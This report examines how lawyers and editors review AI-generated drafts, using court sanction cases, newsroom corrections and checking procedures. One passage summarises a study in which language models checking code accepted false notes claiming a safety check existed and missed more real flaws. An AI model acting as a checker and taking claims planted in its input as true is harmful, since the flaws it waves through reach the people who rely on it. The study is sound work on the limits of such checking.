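An explanation gives a reviewer reasons to agree with an AI system's answer, even though seeing the reasoning should also make flaws easier to find. Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the whole exceed its parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues showing that explanations from language models lead users to overestimate how accurate the answers are.

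In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations help under some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task and the reward for getting it right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who mostly had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much people earned for a correct answer. A route drawn through a maze is an ideal explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, and tracing it takes far less time than solving the maze.

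Few explanations in professional work are like that. A paragraph on why a court would probably reject a defence may be clear and well organised, but the reader has to know the cases to judge it. Fok and Weld argue in *In search of verifiability* (2023) that explanations are useful only so far as they let a person verify the AI's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to corroborate. If so, explanations help reviewers least when the output is hard to corroborate, which is when they most need the help.

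A later radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues fits this account. Radiologists were no less likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only the answer. The reasoning would have helped them only if they could check each step against the image or their own knowledge.

Linked sources are better suited to checking, because they lead to something outside the AI's own text. They can still mislead. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought at least one cited passage supported the assistant's wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. The time needed to check a passage properly depends on where the link opens. A link to the first page of a 60-page judgment saves little time, but one that opens at the relevant paragraph, with the sentences before and after it visible, lets a lawyer compare "six years"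 with "four years" in seconds. Highlighting only the sentence that seems to agree with the AI's text could make reviewers more likely to miss an exception in the next sentence.

### A second AI or a citation checker

The simplest automated check looks up every reference in a database. It can confirm that a case exists, that the name matches the citation and that a quotation appears in the text. Because it relies on the database rather than a language model's training, it does not repeat references that the drafting model made up. It is inexpensive and works the same way on every reference, so it is well suited to catching made-up cases, where human attention is least reliable. But it would miss the wrong time limit in the brief, because the 2019 ruling is real, and it cannot find an authority that the draft left out.

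Judging whether a ruling supports a sentence requires interpretation, and software usually needs a language model to attempt it. Damien Charlotin, who maintains the largest public list of court decisions on AI errors, has built an AI-powered reference checker called Pelaikan, according to Scientific American. A firm that buys such a product should ask for separate catch rates for cases that do not exist and for real cases that do not support the claim. A single combined rate could be high merely because the test contained many made-up cases.

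A second model can also repeat the first one's mistakes. Liu and Gao had language models check code for security flaws, with notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. When a note falsely stated that the code contained a safety check, the models accepted the claim and detected up to 19 percentage points fewer real flaws. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and often found it. A second AI that reads a draft containing the words "as the court confirmed in 2019" may likewise accept the claim without checking it.

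Telling the models to be sceptical did not solve this. The most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. They had more success when the model compared each note with the code in a separate query, then did a final audit that displayed the notes it had refuted. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. For a legal brief, the equivalent would be to give the checker one sentence and the full ruling, without the surrounding argument, and ask whether the ruling supports the sentence.

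If a file is missing information, a second AI working from that file will lack the same information as the first, just as a second human reviewer would, even if the second AI comes from another company.

People may also check less once they know software has already checked. The MIT Media Lab followed people who used AI to help them judge whether news was real. They did better with the AI's help, but by the fourth week they were worse at judging alone than they had been at the start, mainly because they missed more fake items. According to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, the researchers concluded that the effect depends on whether the AI acts "as a coach, versus as a crutch". A citation checker that only displays a tick is closer to the crutch. However, the study measured what people could do without the AI, so it is more relevant to lost skill than to whether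 people check less while a checker is running.

The harm from reviewers relaxing depends on how many errors the checker catches. If a reviewer who used to catch half of all errors stops looking, the checker has to catch at least half to leave clients no worse off. A database lookup can do this for made-up cases, but it catches no omissions. A firm can limit the damage by describing the result narrowly, for example as "case found in database" rather than "citation verified", and by telling reviewers to spend the time they save checking whether the source supports the claim.

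The figures below come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning or short training | Boston University; Puppart and Aru | More checking of summaries but not of mathematics; no significant fall in over-reliance | Rejection of right answers rose from 19% to 37% |
| Warning at the moment of decision | *AI Watchdog* | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | Small test of manipulation, not of factual errors |
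| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues' second trial | Scores rose by 7.6 points | A green light on a wrong answer may discourage checking |
| Deciding first and other forcing steps | *To Trust or to Think*; Everett and colleagues | Agreement with wrong AI fell from 64% to 48%; no gain from going first in diagnosis | Takes time and leads people to set aside good advice |
| Explanations | Bansal and colleagues; Vasconcelos and colleagues | More acceptance in general; less over-reliance when checking is easy | Persuasive even when wrong |
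| Linked sources | Chanda and colleagues | Physicians usually kept the right answer if they judged that no source supported the AI's wrong one | A relevant passage can seem to support a wrong claim |
| Database lookup of citations | No controlled trial discussed here | Exposes made-up cases | Passes real cases that the draft misdescribes, and misses omissions |
| Second AI | Liu and Gao | Checking each claim separately raised accuracy by 12 points for one of two models | Tends to accept false assurances and lacks the same missing facts |

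## What court records show about lawyers' checking

Courts have produced the best-documented record of failed reviews, although it covers only the errors that someone else noticed. Court filings are mostly public, and the opposing lawyer's job includes looking for weaknesses in them. The judge has to decide whether the cited authorities support the argument, and may describe any invented ones in a written decision. In everyday work, a failed review seldom becomes public. If a physician signs a note with the wrong dose, for example, the error stays in a confidential file, and few people outside the clinic have a reason to look for it.

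### The Charlotin database

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. It also includes some decisions where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

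The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 on 29 December 2025, so he has apparently added more than 200 older cases since. The latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. However, the growth of the whole list has also slowed, from about five cases a day between mid-May and 10 October to about three and a half a day over the next six weeks. That supports a real decline, unless Charlotin spent less time searching.

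Lawyers account for a minority of the cases. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. The yearly total could rise despite the quarterly fall because 2026 began at a high level.

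An entry does not necessarily mean the court punished anyone. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The list also needs some cleaning before analysis. When Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 117 US lawyer entries for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in October 2025, she had to remove a duplicate and two cases that did not involve lawyers.

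Most entries do not identify the AI tool. Of the 117 US lawyer entries that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 of them name a product sold specifically to lawyers. A firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal research software would still risk filing AI errors.

### What the count leaves out

The database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, roughly compares some 955 documented hallucination cases with about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. But many of the 40 million cases involved no AI, and the 955 include only errors that a court discovered.

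The estimated rate of faulty briefs depends almost entirely on what one assumes about how many briefs were AI-assisted and what share of the faulty ones courts noticed. Clio puts the number of individual filings at roughly 200 million. If 2 million of them were AI-assisted briefs, the 955 known cases would amount to about one in 2,100. If courts noticed only one faulty brief in 20, the true rate would be about one in 100. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. This is fair as a comment on the cases he has found, but the list cannot show how many errors went unnoticed.

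Court records also don't show how often lawyers catch invented cases, because one that a lawyer deletes before filing never appears in them. A rise in the number of invented cases found in filings could therefore mean that lawyers are checking less carefully, that more of them are using AI, or that opponents and judges have become better at spotting invented cases.

An invented case is easier to expose than a false account of a real one. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. If errors are shifting this way, the number that courts detect could fall faster than the number that lawyers file.

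Other sources do not fill the gap. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker reached 100 cases in October, but that total combines suspected and confirmed cases. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would make the record of detected errors more complete, but it would still omit undetected ones. Researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings to estimate how many errors go undetected.

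### Forty-two errors at Sullivan & Cromwell

In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to tell the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan about AI errors in its filing in a cross-border insolvency case. The firm had the safeguards that advisers usually recommend: a policy on AI use, training for its lawyers, and a second review before filing. Opposing counsel found 42 inaccuracies in the filing that the firm had missed during both drafting and the second review.

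A careful reader can overlook one wrong citation, but even a poor reviewer with only a one-in-ten chance of catching each error would miss all 42 about once in 80 attempts (0.9 to the power of 42 is roughly 0.012). The true odds would be less extreme, because a reader who misses one error tends to miss others of the same kind, but it is still more likely that nobody systematically compared the citations with their sources. A second review that consists of another reading adds little protection, for the reasons given in the discussion of second reviewers.

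Opposing counsel, by contrast, had to answer the argument, which meant looking up the authorities behind it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) cites the case in explaining why lawyers now need to check the other side's filings as well as their own.

### Five signatures and no check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they believe, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable case for changing it. A February 2026 order from the US District Court for the District of Kansas, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, shows that a lawyer can sign a filing after very little inquiry.

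Five lawyers signed two briefs for a company suing over patents on cursor images. The main drafter, who had more than 30 years' experience, had used ChatGPT twice to find supporting cases. The second time, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. He told the court that he had meant to check the results but did not, either because he thought he already had or because of a family crisis.

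The other four signers did not check the citations either:

- The lead lawyer on the case never looked at the briefs.
- A senior colleague, who was abroad on holiday when the firm filed them, never reviewed them.
- An associate made small edits to the drafter's work, but nobody expected him to question the law in it.
- The local lawyer in Kansas read both briefs on the day they were due. No quotation or citation caught his attention, so he checked none of them.

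The local lawyer's account is the most instructive. He had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, an error visible on the page. The invented quotations looked normal, so reading the draft carefully gave him no reason to open the cases.

The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI for drafting court documents, and its lawyers argued that they therefore had no reason to suspect anything. The ban did not cover the drafter, who worked for a different firm. The judge held that the duty to inquire could not be delegated and that all five had violated the rule. She fined the drafter $5,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the lead lawyer and his senior colleague $3,000 each. She imposed no further sanction on the associate, whose superiors had put him in an untenable position.

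The opponent had listed the errors in a table attached to its reply, but the judge did not learn of them until she reviewed the motions several months later. An error can therefore remain before a court for some time after the other side has found it.

### Corrections that kept the false law

Lawyers sometimes fail to check the sources even after a warning. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited a real decision for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have financial interests aligned with the companies they serve.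 That decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and did not contain the principle.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief containing errors. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and he filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm. The firm's AI policy and its training of more than 200 employees had not prevented the errors, but they were enough to protect it from sanctions.

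According to Vaquill AI, an Oregon court refused to accept a correction that deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law they were cited for, and called the correction a cover-up. In Nevada, lawyers who had cited fake cases submitted a corrected brief that contained more of them, Masnick writes in *ai hallucinations*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from a case after fictitious citations appeared in three filings.

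These corrections treated the errors as slips in the text. Once a lawyer learns that one citation is false, the whole draft becomes suspect, because every other authority from the same tool went through the same inadequate check. The sensible response is to open every authority and be frank with the court. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months in June and fined them $2,500 each. It said that a lighter sanction might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the filing.

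### Opponents who do not check

Opposing lawyers do not always catch what the signer missed, though the database may give the impression that they do. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which one former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then wrote a proposed order that cited both cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it.

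Two lawyers and a judge had accepted the cases. On appeal, the man whose lawyer had drafted the order argued that the trial court was wrong to rely on them. The appeal court agreed, but held in March 2026 that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had put the cases in the proposed order without verifying them.

In an earlier California appeal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but declined to award legal fees to the other side, which had not spotted them. A Minnesota judge called a similar failure to spot fabricated citations "troubling" but imposed no sanction. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, considers punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate a slippery slope. It is reasonable to treat those lawyers differently from the ones who file fabricated citations, since they made no false statement to the court.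 But a lawyer who copies an opponent's fake case into a draft order has put it before the judge and should be held responsible.

If opponents and judges can miss two invented cases, they presumably also miss many real cases that a brief misdescribes, so the court record probably leaves out many errors of this kind.

### A checking sequence for a brief

A lawyer can check the authorities cited in a draft in five steps, starting with the easiest. Each step makes sense only if the authority has passed the earlier ones.

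| Step | Question | What software can do | What the lawyer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Is there such a decision, at this citation, from this court? | Look up every citation in a database | Resolve any mismatch, or remove the authority |
| 2. Quotation | Does the decision contain these exact words? | Search its full text | Check who is speaking and what the draft has cut |
| 3. Support | Does the decision establish what the draft says it does? | Find the likely passage and flag doubtful cases | Read the passage and enough of the decision to judge it |
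| 4. Current law | Has a later court or statute changed it? | Flag later decisions that criticise or overrule it | Decide whether the change affects the point at issue |
| 5. Facts | Does each factual statement match the evidence in the case? | Open the cited page of the record | Compare the two, and look for qualifications the draft left out |

The Kansas order lists eleven numbered problems in the main brief, so it is possible to estimate what each checking step would have caught. Only one problem involved a wholly invented case, and another was a wrong citation for a real one. A database lookup should have exposed both. Searching the cited decisions for the quoted words would have exposed seven more, including one where the words were genuine but came from a different case. The remaining two contained no false quotation, and the lawyers could have caught them only by reading the decisions.

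Inexpensive software could therefore have flagged nine of the eleven items. It could not have repaired the brief, because several of the invented quotations also misrepresented what the courts had decided. One decision had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong reading of a patent, the opposite of what the brief needed. Deleting the quotation marks there would have satisfied the second step but not the third, as in Delaware.

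Free tools already cover part of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes those of Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records. For the fourth step, lawyers have long used citators, databases that show how later decisions treated a case. A citator's warning may concern a different part of the decision from the one cited, so a lawyer still has to read what changed.

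The third step takes the most time, and the argument that verification can cancel the savings from AI is strongest there. A lawyer who has to set priorities could begin with the authorities that fit the argument best. In the Kansas case, the false authorities were highly specific to the motion and strongly favourable. The Denver Gazette (2026) reported that a lawyer in a Denver appeal had asked ChatGPT for a case from that court to support her argument. ChatGPT supplied a plausible name and an invented holding. She cited seven nonexistent cases in all and received a $1,000 fine.

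The sequence should cover the final text. In Delaware, the lawyer did not recheck the citations after his colleagues had reviewed them. In Kansas, three of the false quotations also appeared in the second brief because the drafter had copied the passage from the first. If a legal statement changes after the check, the lawyer should repeat the third step for that statement. Copied paragraphs need the same checks as new ones.

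These five steps will not reveal a contrary authority that the draft leaves out. Finding one takes a separate search. The lawyer also needs a record of which authorities have passed which step, to avoid the Kansas drafter's uncertainty about whether he had already checked his citations. A later section covers what that record should contain.

### What the new rules require

Professional guidance generally leaves the method of checking to lawyers. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI says that a firm's managers must set clear policies and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. A Texas ethics opinion tells lawyers to always verify the accuracy of an AI tool's output. Courts have gone further, but their approaches differ.

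The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted a new rule on 20 November 2026. It requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From January 2027, the court can respond to a violation by disregarding the affected issue, striking the document or deciding the appeal against the offender. It can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

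Florida amended its Rule 2.515 to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Individual federal judges have written stricter orders. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* calls for a statement signed by everyone who helped to draft a filing. A magistrate judge in eastern Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI to name the tool, identify the passages it produced and certify that every citation to the law or the record is accurate. The federal court in Connecticut has issued a notice to lawyers and litigants on AI-assisted research.

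England and Wales may take a lighter approach to legal argument. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report for consultation, proposes no new rule for pleadings or skeleton arguments, provided that the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The report also quotes or summarises several foreign rules, including the Pennsylvania, Texas and New South Wales rules in the table.

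| Rule or proposal | What the signer has to state | Checking steps it names |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | A human verified all cited authorities and quotations | Existence and quotation; support only if "verified" includes it |
| Florida | The authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately | Existence; possibly quotation and support |
| Judge's order, Colorado | Whether contributors used AI; if so, that a human reviewed AI-drafted language for accuracy and that the citations are real | Existence, plus accuracy in general |
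| Magistrate judge's order, eastern Pennsylvania | Which tool, which passages, and that every citation to law or record is accurate | Existence and facts; quotation and support if "accurate" includes them |
| Northern District of Texas | On the first page, that the party prepared the brief with generative AI | None |
| New South Wales, submissions prepared with AI | All citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case | Existence; support in part |
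| Civil Justice Council, pleadings and skeleton arguments | The name of the responsible lawyer | None beyond existing duties |

The Delaware case shows why the wording of these rules matters. The corrected brief cited real decisions but kept the false statements, without the quotation marks. On a narrow reading, a lawyer could have certified it under Florida's rule, and perhaps under the Tenth Circuit's. Rule 11 would still have applied, since an invented principle is not existing law. None of the rules in the table expressly requires lawyers to check that an authority is still good law, although the older duty covers that too.

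The Civil Justice Council proposes stricter rules for AI use in evidence than in legal argument. A lawyer would have to declare that AI did not generate the content of a trial witness statement, or rephrase or strengthen what the witness said. Expert witnesses would have to say which AI tools they used and how, except for administrative tasks such as transcription. In a survey that the Council cites, 20% of 525 experts said they had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. The stricter rules make sense because anyone can check a skeleton argument against the published cases, but the source for a witness statement is the witness's memory. The Council points out that a statement prepared with AI could mislead if nobody has to keep notes or recordings of the interview.

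### Whether special certification helps

One argument for certification is that it reminds lawyers to verify their work just before filing. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, a warning during the task worked better than a briefing beforehand. Certification may also help people who represent themselves, who account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database, because they have no professional training and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The Civil Justice Council reaches no conclusion on this. It accepts that a declaration might at least alert the court to unreliable material from such litigants, though they could ignore the requirement.

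Opponents reply that lawyers already certify their filings by signing them. All five lawyers who signed the briefs in Kansas had certified them this way, though two had not read them. A lawyer who signs a brief unread may well sign a certificate unread too. Clio argues that courts probably need compliance with existing rules rather than new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region and declined to adopt it.

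Disclosing AI use could lead to more questions and delay, according to the Civil Justice Council, which also says AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when and how someone used it. Naming the tool might also suggest that responsibility has shifted from the lawyer to the software. Rules that apply only when a lawyer used AI also depend on the signer knowing that a colleague used it, and the other four Kansas signers did not know. These rules do not cover false citations that people produce without AI, such as the four that Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues found in law students' work.

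There are stronger objections to having lawyers disclose AI use than to having them certify that someone checked the brief. Knowing that a brief involved AI doesn't help a judge tell whether its authorities are sound. Certification that a named person opened each authority and confirmed that it supports the point is specific enough for a court to test, and a false certification is harder to excuse as an oversight. The Colorado order is weaker in this respect because it lets the filer rely on a review by "another human".

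Courts could also require something that is difficult to produce without doing some of the checking. Lawyer Ex Machina describes Shay Elbaum's proposal that anyone who cites an unpublished decision should attach a copy. Nobody can download a real copy of an invented case, although the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem in 2023, submitted opinions that ChatGPT had written. An attachment would save the opponent and the judge a search, but it would not prove that the lawyer had read the decision. Another option is to require certification only from offenders. The Ninth Circuit imposed this requirement for two years on the firm of the lawyers it suspended, and the Kansas judge ordered two of the lawyers in that case to file descriptions of their new checking procedures.

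There is little evidence on whether any of these rules reduces errors. The quarterly count began to fall before the Tenth Circuit announced its rule, and Charlotin's explanation for the decline is mainly technical. The rule takes effect in January 2027. Researchers could test its effect by checking every citation in a sample of appeal briefs from before and after that date, both from the Tenth Circuit and from the Fifth, which has no such rule. Counting sanctions would be a poor substitute, because a court that has just adopted a rule is likely to look harder for violations.

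## What published corrections show about newsroom checking

When a news organisation learns it has published an error, it may correct the article, remove it or add an editors' note explaining what happened. These notices are journalism's nearest equivalent to the court record, but no opposing lawyer or judge has a duty to check a news story. Competitors and the people named in the story are the most likely to find a mistake.

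In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI failures for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. By mid-October it had 33 entries, the oldest from January 2023. More than a third mainly concern fake or impersonated writers and experts. Others concern AI-altered pictures, or opinion pieces that were written with AI but had no reported factual errors. About a dozen describe errors in AI-assisted copy that a journalist or editor should have caught. The table gives examples of the main types.

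| What failed | Case | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations | New York Times, 2026: an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views, printed as his own words | Not stated |
| | Ars Technica, 2026: words that a software engineer never wrote | Not stated |
| | Peter Vandermeersch's blog on journalism, 2026 | A reporter at the Dutch newspaper NRC |
| Invented people | Berlingske, 2026: experts in an article on drinking water | A reporter at another Danish newspaper |
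| | Wired, 2025: a story by a fake freelance that the magazine later called an AI fabrication | Wired, after an unusual request for payment |
| Wrong facts | CNET, 2023: explainers on personal finance | Critics of one story, then CNET's own audit |
| | Politiken, 2025: a fact box with wrong prizes and books | Not stated |
| | Harper's Bazaar (Netherlands), 2025: misdescribed novels | The author of one of the novels |
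| AI text published unread | Chicago Sun-Times, 2025: a reading list with books that do not exist | Not stated |
| | Telegraph, 2026: a chatbot's offer of extra subheadings, left in a news story | Not stated |
| | Bristol Live, 2026: a chatbot's offer of other headlines, left in a Facebook post | Facebook users |

Most of the people known to have noticed these errors worked outside the newsroom. When editors became suspicious on their own, something other than the writing sometimes alerted them. For example, an editor at the Mississippi Free Press accepted an AI-written column and began to doubt its author only when the name on the invoice did not match.

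Editors at Science magazine edited and published a story without discovering that its author was impersonating a real journalist, Caroline Williams. Williams later saw the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and said it took several rounds of editing to make it publishable. Science learned of the deception three months after publication, from Williams's posts warning other editors. Two of the story's quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories.

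### What corrections leave out

CNET's audit of its AI-drafted articles gives some idea of how many errors escape notice. The technology site had published 77 short explainers that its editors outlined, generated with an in-house AI system and then edited. After critics found factual errors in one, CNET checked them all and corrected 41, or 53%. Many of the errors were small, such as an incomplete company name, and the system predates the models that newsrooms use now. But if CNET had corrected only the article that drew complaints, its published corrections would have shown one faulty article instead of 41.

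An error also stays out of the record if the publisher does not admit it. Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive, realised in late 2025 that two of his posts contained quotations made up by AI, but did not correct them. The NRC reporter later could not verify quotations in 15 of 53 posts.

CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a case at the Sacramento Bee, whose owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to rewrite reporters' stories for different audiences. One rewritten article confused the experiences of several women who had accused a politician of sexual assault. The reporters behind the original story reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but even they missed the mistake. The Bee removed the incorrect sentence without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive said that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had found one attribution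 unclear.

Some kinds of error are also easier for outsiders to notice. A person who reads an invented quotation under their own name knows at once that it is false. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noticed that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent experts from the foundation in two months, according to Techdirt's *hallucinations*. A wrong profit figure in a summary of company results may have no such victim to notice it, so the tracker probably overstates the share of AI errors that are invented quotations.

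Like Charlotin's database of court decisions, the tracker cannot give an error rate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive press freedom as the capacity to control and learn from mistakes* points out that much about newsrooms' use of generative AI is still unknown. The tracker also does not reliably show a trend. It has 21 entries for 2026 and 10 for 2025, but older incidents are still being added. The version that Tobitt published in April lacked six incidents that had already happened.

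### The experts whom nobody could find

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report by the country's official economic advisers, who had compared treating drinking water with banning pesticide spraying to keep it clean. The article quoted three experts. A reporter at Information, another Danish newspaper, could not find two of them. The third was a real researcher, but he had not spoken to Berlingske and worked at a different university from the one the article gave, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026).

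Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* that the journalist had used an internal AI tool in breach of the newspaper's guidelines. According to Tobitt, the tool was supposed to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but its input did not include that article, and it made up the quotations.

An editor could not have told from the output that the input was missing, because the names were ordinary Danish ones and the universities were real. But an editor who looked up the three professors in the universities' staff directories would probably have found the problem in a few minutes.

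The article also misquoted the advisers' report, in a way that is harder to catch. In the printed version, water treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. The report contained that judgement, but also a caveat that both estimates were uncertain, which the article left out. An editor who searched the report for the last part of the quotation would have found it word for word and could easily have missed the omission.

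Berlingske removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. It then hired an outside consultant to examine the journalist's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found no further errors caused by breaches of the AI rules, but did find small errors unrelated to AI in four articles. The journalist returned to work in late June.

This outcome suggests that the article was a single lapse by that journalist, though it relies on the newspaper's own account of the review. The consultant examined only one person's work, so the review does not show whether colleagues made similar mistakes. The four articles with ordinary errors show that newspapers also publish mistakes without AI. To measure how many mistakes AI adds, a newspaper would have to commission the same review for a random sample of articles written with and without it.

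### Five rounds of editing and 26 faulty quotations

Steven Rosenbaum, an American media entrepreneur, used ChatGPT and Claude while working on *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. Five days after publication in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation from an unnamed government researcher. Two days later the paper put the story on its front page.

The Times checked only parts of the book and found more than half a dozen faulty quotations. Its report, reprinted as Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds:

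- The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words attributed to her.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books were not in it, and that they were also wrong about the science.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
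- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation as his own. He had not written the second half, although he thought it compatible with his work.

In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says he eventually found 26 quotations that did not hold up. In *Steven Rosenbaum*, Harbinger (2026) says that AI fabricated about 20 quotations and that some 30 people had worked on the book. The manuscript had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

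Those changes show that people read the text closely, and they caught some AI errors. Rosenbaum writes that early hallucinations were easy to spot because they came with dead links or false reference numbers. The quotations that got through read well. An editor can make a paragraph clearer, question its logic and fix its punctuation without finding out whether Swisher said the words it quotes.

Rosenbaum says AI also "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, an accurate quotation could have passed a check in one round and become false in the next. This would explain the half-genuine McIntyre quotation well, but it is less convincing for the passages attributed to Barrett, who said she avoids the terms they use. Saved drafts would show which quotations were false from the start.

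Checking the sources would have taken far less time than the editing, which took 15 months. The book has more than 400 citations. At ten minutes each, one person could have opened 400 of them in about 67 hours, less than two working weeks. Some would have taken longer, particularly those that cite a whole book without a page number. Rosenbaum has since paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed Swisher's words with her directly.

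### Nine minutes per story

A reviewer who knows how to check a story still needs the time to do it. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that the business site published at least 52 articles under one writer's name on 8 October 2026. Waugh estimates that the writer produces about 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted content is rewritten from other sources, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity.

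A writer who publishes 52 articles in an eight-hour day without breaks has 9.2 minutes for each (480 ÷ 52), or just under 14 minutes in a twelve-hour day. The average article would have about 385 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. In the same time, the writer also has to choose the story, instruct the AI system and publish the result.

Suppose an article contains three quotations and six other facts. At two minutes per quotation and one minute per fact, checking it takes 12 minutes, more than the nine minutes available for the whole article in an eight-hour day. The writer could check it more quickly if it draws on a single press release, but nine minutes would rarely be enough to phone someone and wait for an answer.

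An editor can use this calculation to test a production target. If a story takes 20 minutes to check, one person can check 24 in eight hours, and checking 52 in that time would take more than two people doing nothing else. The calculation does not prove that the articles contain errors, and colleagues may share the work behind the byline. Low volume does not guarantee accuracy either, since CNET's 77 explainers were only about 1% of what it published in that period.

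### A checking sequence for AI-assisted copy

The cases suggest five steps for checking news copy:

1. Trace every quotation to a recording, a transcript or the original document. Compare the exact words, and read the sentences before and after them.
2. Confirm that every person quoted exists, holds the position stated and said the words on the occasion described.
3. Open every other source and compare it with the copy, including names, dates and figures.
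4. Go back to the main source and look for anything important that the copy leaves out, such as a caveat or a conflict of interest.
5. After the last edit, repeat the relevant steps for every quotation, name and figure that has changed, then read the final version from beginning to end.

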